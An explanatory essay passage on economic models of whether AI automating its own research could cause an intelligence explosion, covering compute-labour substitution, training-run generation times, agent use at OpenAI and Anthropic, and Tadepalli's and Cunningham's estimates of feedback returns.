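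The versions differ on whether the companies were buying computing or large experiments. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to a salary, but a large experiment comes to need 100 times as much of it. The experiment then costs ten times more relative to a salary. If a company puts more of its budget into chips, it is buying more of something that got cheaper under the first reading, which suggests that chips can replace staff. Under the second, it is paying more for something that its staff can't replace.

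The two estimates are too far apart for noise alone to explain the difference. With the paper's larger standard errors, which allow for poor data, the rough 95% ranges are 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. Davidson's preferred range, 0.83 to 1, falls between them.

Whether algorithms improve explosively in Whitfill and Wu's model depends on which side of 1 σ is on:

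- If σ is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when λ is larger than β, just as in the model that ignores experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts. With equal weights on labour and compute, half of λ has to exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed human staff could then cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

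With the earlier example values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress accelerates in the first case but slows in the second, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. It slows even though the pace has no upper limit at any level of technology. Forethought's adjustment for a lab with fixed hardware, which halved its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, has about the same effect as moving from the first case to the second.

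The second version also weakens Davidson's argument that better algorithms allow more experiments. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest models equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The lab could get around this limit by learning to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the usual size is just as informative, the lab can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed level of skill at extrapolation makes no difference, so the researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

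Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The paper had only one reported figure, from 2024, for how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training, and it assumes that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in the data for the second version, and the paper warns that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research.

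The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change its estimate, and doing so changes it enormously. That is some reason to take the second version more seriously. Both versions treat all employees as equally able, so they are better evidence about extra copies than about smarter ones.

### The length of a training run

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to wait for its next model. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one pass through the feedback loop takes. In AI, some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that manages its own work. Designing and training a new model takes months, and developing the successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to soon stop producing gains unless the slower loops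 also make progress.

Suppose a lab spends three months designing a model and three months training it. Unlimited copies might cut the design time to almost nothing, but training would still take three months, so the lab would release models at most twice as often. The copies could also shorten training by finding more efficient methods, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that such improvements could bring the training time close to zero.

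A minimum generation time rules out a true singularity, in which AI becomes infinitely capable by some date. If every loop takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. In Ord's model, a singularity requires infinitely many loops in a finite time. This is possible if the loops take a year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, because they all fit into two years. But if they take a year, then half a year, then a third, and so on, the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs, however much AI improves in each loop.

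But progress can still be extremely fast. Suppose that each loop adds the square of the current level of technology. Starting from 2, the level goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. If each loop takes three months, this takes a year. The continuous version, which has no minimum time per loop, reaches infinity after six weeks.

Ord considers a gentler path quite plausible. Suppose efficiency doubles with each loop, the first loop takes 12 months, and each later one takes 25% less time than the last. With no minimum loop time, the number of doublings would approach infinity as the four-year mark neared. If no loop can take less than three months, progress accelerates for the first three years and then settles at four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth, until efficiency approaches some upper limit. More copies could bring the lab to that steady pace sooner. To exceed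 it, the lab would need shorter training runs or bigger gains from each run.

### AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading labs already use large numbers of AI agents for research. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, each researcher was using 5.7 days of agent work per day, up from 0.5 in May, and more than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

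The agents' success varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, estimates that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. It also breaks down the results by type of task. More figures appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

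| Type of task at OpenAI | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not come only from better models. If a lab gives its agents harder work as they improve, these figures would understate their progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the length of real research tasks agents can do reliably is growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. The changing mix of tasks may explain part of that gap.

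Running more copies doesn't remove these differences. Suppose a project requires launching a training run, monitoring it and writing serving code. If success on each task is independent, an agent completes all three without help about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25). Extra agents could monitor many more training runs, but the lab would still be waiting for the serving code.

Whether more attempts at the serving code would help depends on whether 25% is the chance of success on each task or the share of tasks that agents can do at all. OpenAI's figures don't show which is closer to the truth, and someone would still have to find the attempt that worked. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

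Human attention also limits the number of useful copies. Over the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If each task takes half an hour of a researcher's time, 16 tasks fill an eight-hour day, however many agents are available. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

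Anthropic's measure of automation shows the same dependence on people. In August, Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. A person supervised even the 26% of the work that Claude led. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to judge AI's work has its own risks.

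OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Losing 30% of their computing power therefore seems about as bad to them as losing 40% of their colleagues, which suggests that they find computing power slightly harder to replace. The similar percentages also roughly support the equal weights in Davidson's formula, although the answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade.

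The overall pace of progress has risen much less than the number of agents. After an 11-week review inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Claude also became far more capable over the same period, so the gain isn't due to extra copies alone.

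## What changes when a model tracks capability and efficiency separately?

When a model tracks capability and efficiency separately, an intelligence explosion requires both to grow quickly, because neither can make up for a lack of the other. In the standard model, a lab that doubles its efficiency gets twice as many researchers, each of whom can do every part of the job. Tadepalli drops that assumption in an October 2026 model, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and efficiency as how much work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks.

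The model keeps Jones's research equation but replaces the number of researchers with R, the amount of research that the human staff and the AI can do together:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the general level of AI technology. Better technology raises R in two ways:

output per unit of inference compute = c A^η

share of tasks that only humans can do = A^(−μ)

Here c is a constant. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share shrinks by μ%. If η is 1 and μ is 0.5, doubling A doubles the work AI does per chip and cuts the human-only share by 29%.

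### The two conditions

The lab has a fixed number of people and chips. Tadepalli proves that progress then keeps accelerating if, and only if, both of these hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

With the earlier example values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a lab needs 1.78 times as much research capacity each time technology doubles to keep its growth rate steady. To meet the first condition, AI must therefore do more than 1.78 times as much work on the same chips after each doubling, which requires η to be above 0.83.

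The second condition is that the cap on research capacity must also rise more than 1.78-fold with each doubling of technology. The cap is the capacity the lab would have with unlimited copies. To meet this condition, the human-only share has to shrink by more than 20% per doubling if σ is 0.61, or by more than 44% if σ is zero.

### Why neither is enough alone

Tadepalli's formula for research capacity shows how the two limits work. The table gives a lab's capacity as a multiple of what its human staff could do alone, with σ set to 0.61. Each column is a different amount of AI labour, also given as a multiple of the human staff.

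| Share of tasks AI can do | 100 times the staff | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 210 | 320 |
| 99% | 101 | 960 | 7,800 |
| 99.9% | 101 | 1,001 | 10,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, going from 100 to 10,000 times the staff raises capacity by only about 8%. A lab that improves efficiency but not capability faces this limit, because its AI does some tasks in enormous quantities while the tasks left to people determine the pace. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

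Raising capability without efficiency eventually stops helping for a different reason, which is a shortage of AI labour. Suppose the lab has AI labour equal to 100 times its staff. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% helps a great deal, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% does nothing. Each newly automated task takes copies away from the others, and the human staff go back to helping with tasks that AI can also do. Total capacity is the staff plus the copies, or 101 times the staff alone.

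Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to the population growth in Jones's economy. A lab whose efficiency never improves has a fixed population of AI researchers, so its progress eventually slows even if those researchers can do nearly every task.

### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks, so nobody can count the ones that AI can do. Anthropic has come closest by sorting its model research and development into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one, but it released only the totals.

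Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. Converting a time horizon into a share of tasks takes four assumptions:

- The time a human expert needs for a task measures how hard it is.
- AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than it.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours of work it takes.
- Above a certain length, the share of work in longer tasks falls by a constant factor each time the length doubles. Statisticians call this a Pareto tail.

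Together these give

share of work that only humans can do ∝ (time horizon)^(−k)

where k describes how quickly the tail falls. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains. If people still have to do half of the work, three doublings would reduce their part to about 20%, then 8%, then 3%.

The estimate of k comes from only the 15 tasks in METR's test suite that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks above one hour, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. The longest task with a measured human time took 18.5 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks, so applying the formula to those models already requires extrapolating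 beyond its data.

It also gives implausible estimates of how much AI can do today. In METR's sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. With k at 1.31, a 27-hour horizon would leave only about 6% of the work to people. Yet OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, and their success depended heavily on the type of work. Real research is also messier than METR's tasks. METR checks them for 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three.

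Tadepalli's conditions use only the speed at which the human-only share shrinks, not the current share. That makes the mismatch less damaging, but the speed could be wrong too. Naam argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI have grown much more slowly than METR's. With Tadepalli's other central values, though, the capability condition would still hold if horizons doubled only every 15 months, instead of every 131 days as in the trend Tadepalli uses.

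### The estimates

If technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, each condition reduces to a ratio that has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The first ratio is the usual r, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. In the second ratio, a higher σ helps because the lab can more easily work around the tasks that AI can't do.

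Tadepalli uses continuous growth rates, so a rate of 0.69 a year means doubling every year. Efficiency grew at about 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, and the research staff of leading labs grew at 0.86, or 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

For capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's trend since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. He counts only 46% of that growth, because the rest came from larger training runs, which a lab with fixed chips couldn't repeat. With k at 1.31 and σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45. They would fall to about 2.3 using the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) found when it extended the trend back to 2019 with older measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

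Both central estimates are above 1, but the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from plausible ranges:

- In 49% of the draws, both conditions held and an explosion occurred.
- In 37%, only the capability condition held.
- In 7%, only the efficiency condition held.
- In the remaining 7%, neither held.

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Median capability returns were 2.01, well below the central estimate, partly because the simulation draws σ evenly from 0 to 0.83 and most of that range is below 0.61.

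Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The ranges reflect noisy published estimates from a period when AI did little of the research. "Explosion" also covers a wide range of outcomes. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1), where r is the smaller of the two returns. An r of 1.07 would raise the growth rate by about 5%, which would be hard to notice, while an r of 2.1 would more than double it.

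### How fast efficiency is growing

The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from combinations of inputs. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of this growth rate, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows the efficiency returns each estimate would give on its own.

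| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Training compute needed for a given level of language modelling | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Training compute needed for a given level of image recognition | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 0.10 |

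Only the first row measures the cost of running AI. Its estimate is based on the prices of models with public weights between April 2024 and November 2025, with the effect of better hardware subtracted. The low figure in the last row comes from Gundlach and others, who found that most gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on increasing the scale of training. Leaving that row out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the combined efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

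The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. If Tadepalli counted experimental compute as research effort, the rate would be about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and efficiency returns would fall to 0.8.

A small error in either number could therefore move the central estimate across the threshold. Tadepalli points out that, in the model, a policy that lowered efficiency returns by 6% would prevent an explosion however fast capability improved. Regulators would have trouble applying such a policy while estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

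### Why numbers can become the bottleneck

Unlimited copies of GPT-2 are useless because the model can do almost none of the tasks. Once capability has been rising quickly for a while, however, slow growth in AI labour is the more likely obstacle to an explosion.

Suppose AI can do half of a lab's research tasks, and the lab has AI labour equal to 100 times its staff. Ten times as many copies would raise its research capacity by only 6%. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research divides the share of tasks that only humans can do by about 2.5 and multiplies AI labour by 2.1. After four doublings, AI can do about 99% of the tasks, and the cap that the remaining tasks place on research capacity has risen from 6 times the staff's capacity to more than 80,000 times. AI labour has risen only to about 1,900 times the staff, so ten times as many copies would now raise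 capacity nearly sevenfold.

In the model, extra copies become valuable because the AI has become more capable. If capability had stayed at 50%, the same growth in AI labour would have been almost worthless. Further gains in capability also become less valuable when the lab lacks the labour to use them.

### Newer figures

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. With this rate, Tadepalli's formula raises capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1, or to about 4.9 if all of the extra growth came from software. There is some support for the software explanation at Anthropic, where METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the recent acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the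 evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The faster trend may not apply to research as a whole. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

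Even if the faster trend is right, Tadepalli's conclusion changes little, because efficiency returns are still 1.07 and the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

A higher estimate of efficiency growth would matter much more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for progress in AI algorithms of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. A sixfold yearly gain, within that range, would raise efficiency returns to about 2.1 and suggest a much faster explosion. But these estimates measure the fall in training compute needed to reach a given capability, and a lab can't run more copies just because it could have trained its model with less compute. Tadepalli also uses such an estimate to work out how much of the growth in time horizons came from software, so using another for efficiency could count some of the same progress twice.

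Anyone who updates the numerator of these ratios should also update the denominator, the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli uses the growth of human staff because AI did little of the research in the years the data cover, but that is no longer true. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the agents' work had doubled the growth rate of research effort, from 0.86 to 1.72 a year, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would give efficiency returns of only 1.04, and the new time-horizon trend would give capability returns of about 2.1.

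### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli counts doing better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck doesn't mean that the number of copies is the bottleneck. A lab could raise its efficiency by running twice as many copies or by making each copy's work twice as valuable, and making each copy's work more valuable is much of what people mean by making AI smarter.

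This matters most for research taste. The model would treat an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at a task people can already do. The efficiency estimates come mainly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed standard, so they can't show how much such an AI would add. Superhuman taste plays a large part in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but the model doesn't cover an explosion driven by it.

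The model also assumes that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do, including newly automated ones. In practice, a lab may need its most expensive AI model and many attempts for the hardest tasks, while a cheap one handles the easy tasks. If newly automated tasks are costly at first, AI labour will grow more slowly than we would predict from the falling cost of completing an old test.

Because the model sets aside experimental compute, a lab could meet both conditions and still have to wait for chips to test its ideas.

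Finally, people in the model always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so the model is a poor guide to a lab that automates everything. If AI could do every task, the cap on research capacity would disappear, and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in Forethought's model. If automation instead stopped for good at 95%, the model would rule out an explosion. But with σ at 0.61, the lab could still reach about 2,200 times the research capacity of its staff, which might look like an explosion to the people living through it.

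### A single estimate of the feedback loop

In their September 2026 calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research effort increases when AI gets a little more capable, whatever the reason. This lets them avoid defining the share of research that AI can do. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

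In their calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

The estimated actual gain in productivity is about 9% per point, or fourfold when compounded over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, and the loop would fade out without more people or chips.

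The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Labour is also only one input to research. If its share were a third, making everyone four times as productive would raise total research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the gain was 4% per point over the first eight points and 14% over the next eight, the average would be about the same, but the current figure would be close to the threshold. By October 2026, Anthropic employees were saying in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, though according to Infobae, METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

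The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. In a follow-up note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also suggests a way to convert capability into a number of copies. It uses older data on trading training compute for inference compute to estimate that one extra index point is worth roughly 16 to 35% more copies. If the same rate applied over all 16 points, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming they cost the same to run. Like other such conversions, this one has the weakness of implying that enough copies of the older model could do anything the newer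 one can.

By this method, the gain per point also depends on the share of its research budget that a lab spends on running AI. At the upper figure of 35%, the lab would have to spend about half of that budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At the lower figure, even spending all of it would barely be enough. No lab has published its share.

An appendix to the paper separates the efficiency of training AI from the efficiency of running it, and reaches a different conclusion from Tadepalli's. Feedback from better models adds to feedback from cheaper ones, so strong feedback from better models could cause an acceleration even if running them never got cheaper. Much of the disagreement comes from how capability is defined. In Tadepalli's model, greater capability can at most let AI take on every task, whereas in Cunningham and colleagues' model, it can keep increasing the amount of research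 that the same number of copies produces.

A model with a single measure of AI progress can still distinguish faster progress from self-amplifying progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures progress by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks becomes, which again treats better copies and cheaper copies as the same thing. In the basic version of that model, extra staff or chips speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress amplifies itself only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. A doubling of Anthropic's pace therefore doesn't by itself show that an explosion has begun.

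One experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that spending more on the same agents currently adds little to this feedback. METR compared the cost of using human and AI labour to speed up the training of a small GPT-2 model. It estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's results come from a single run on one well-studied problem, where people had already found many of the easy improvements.
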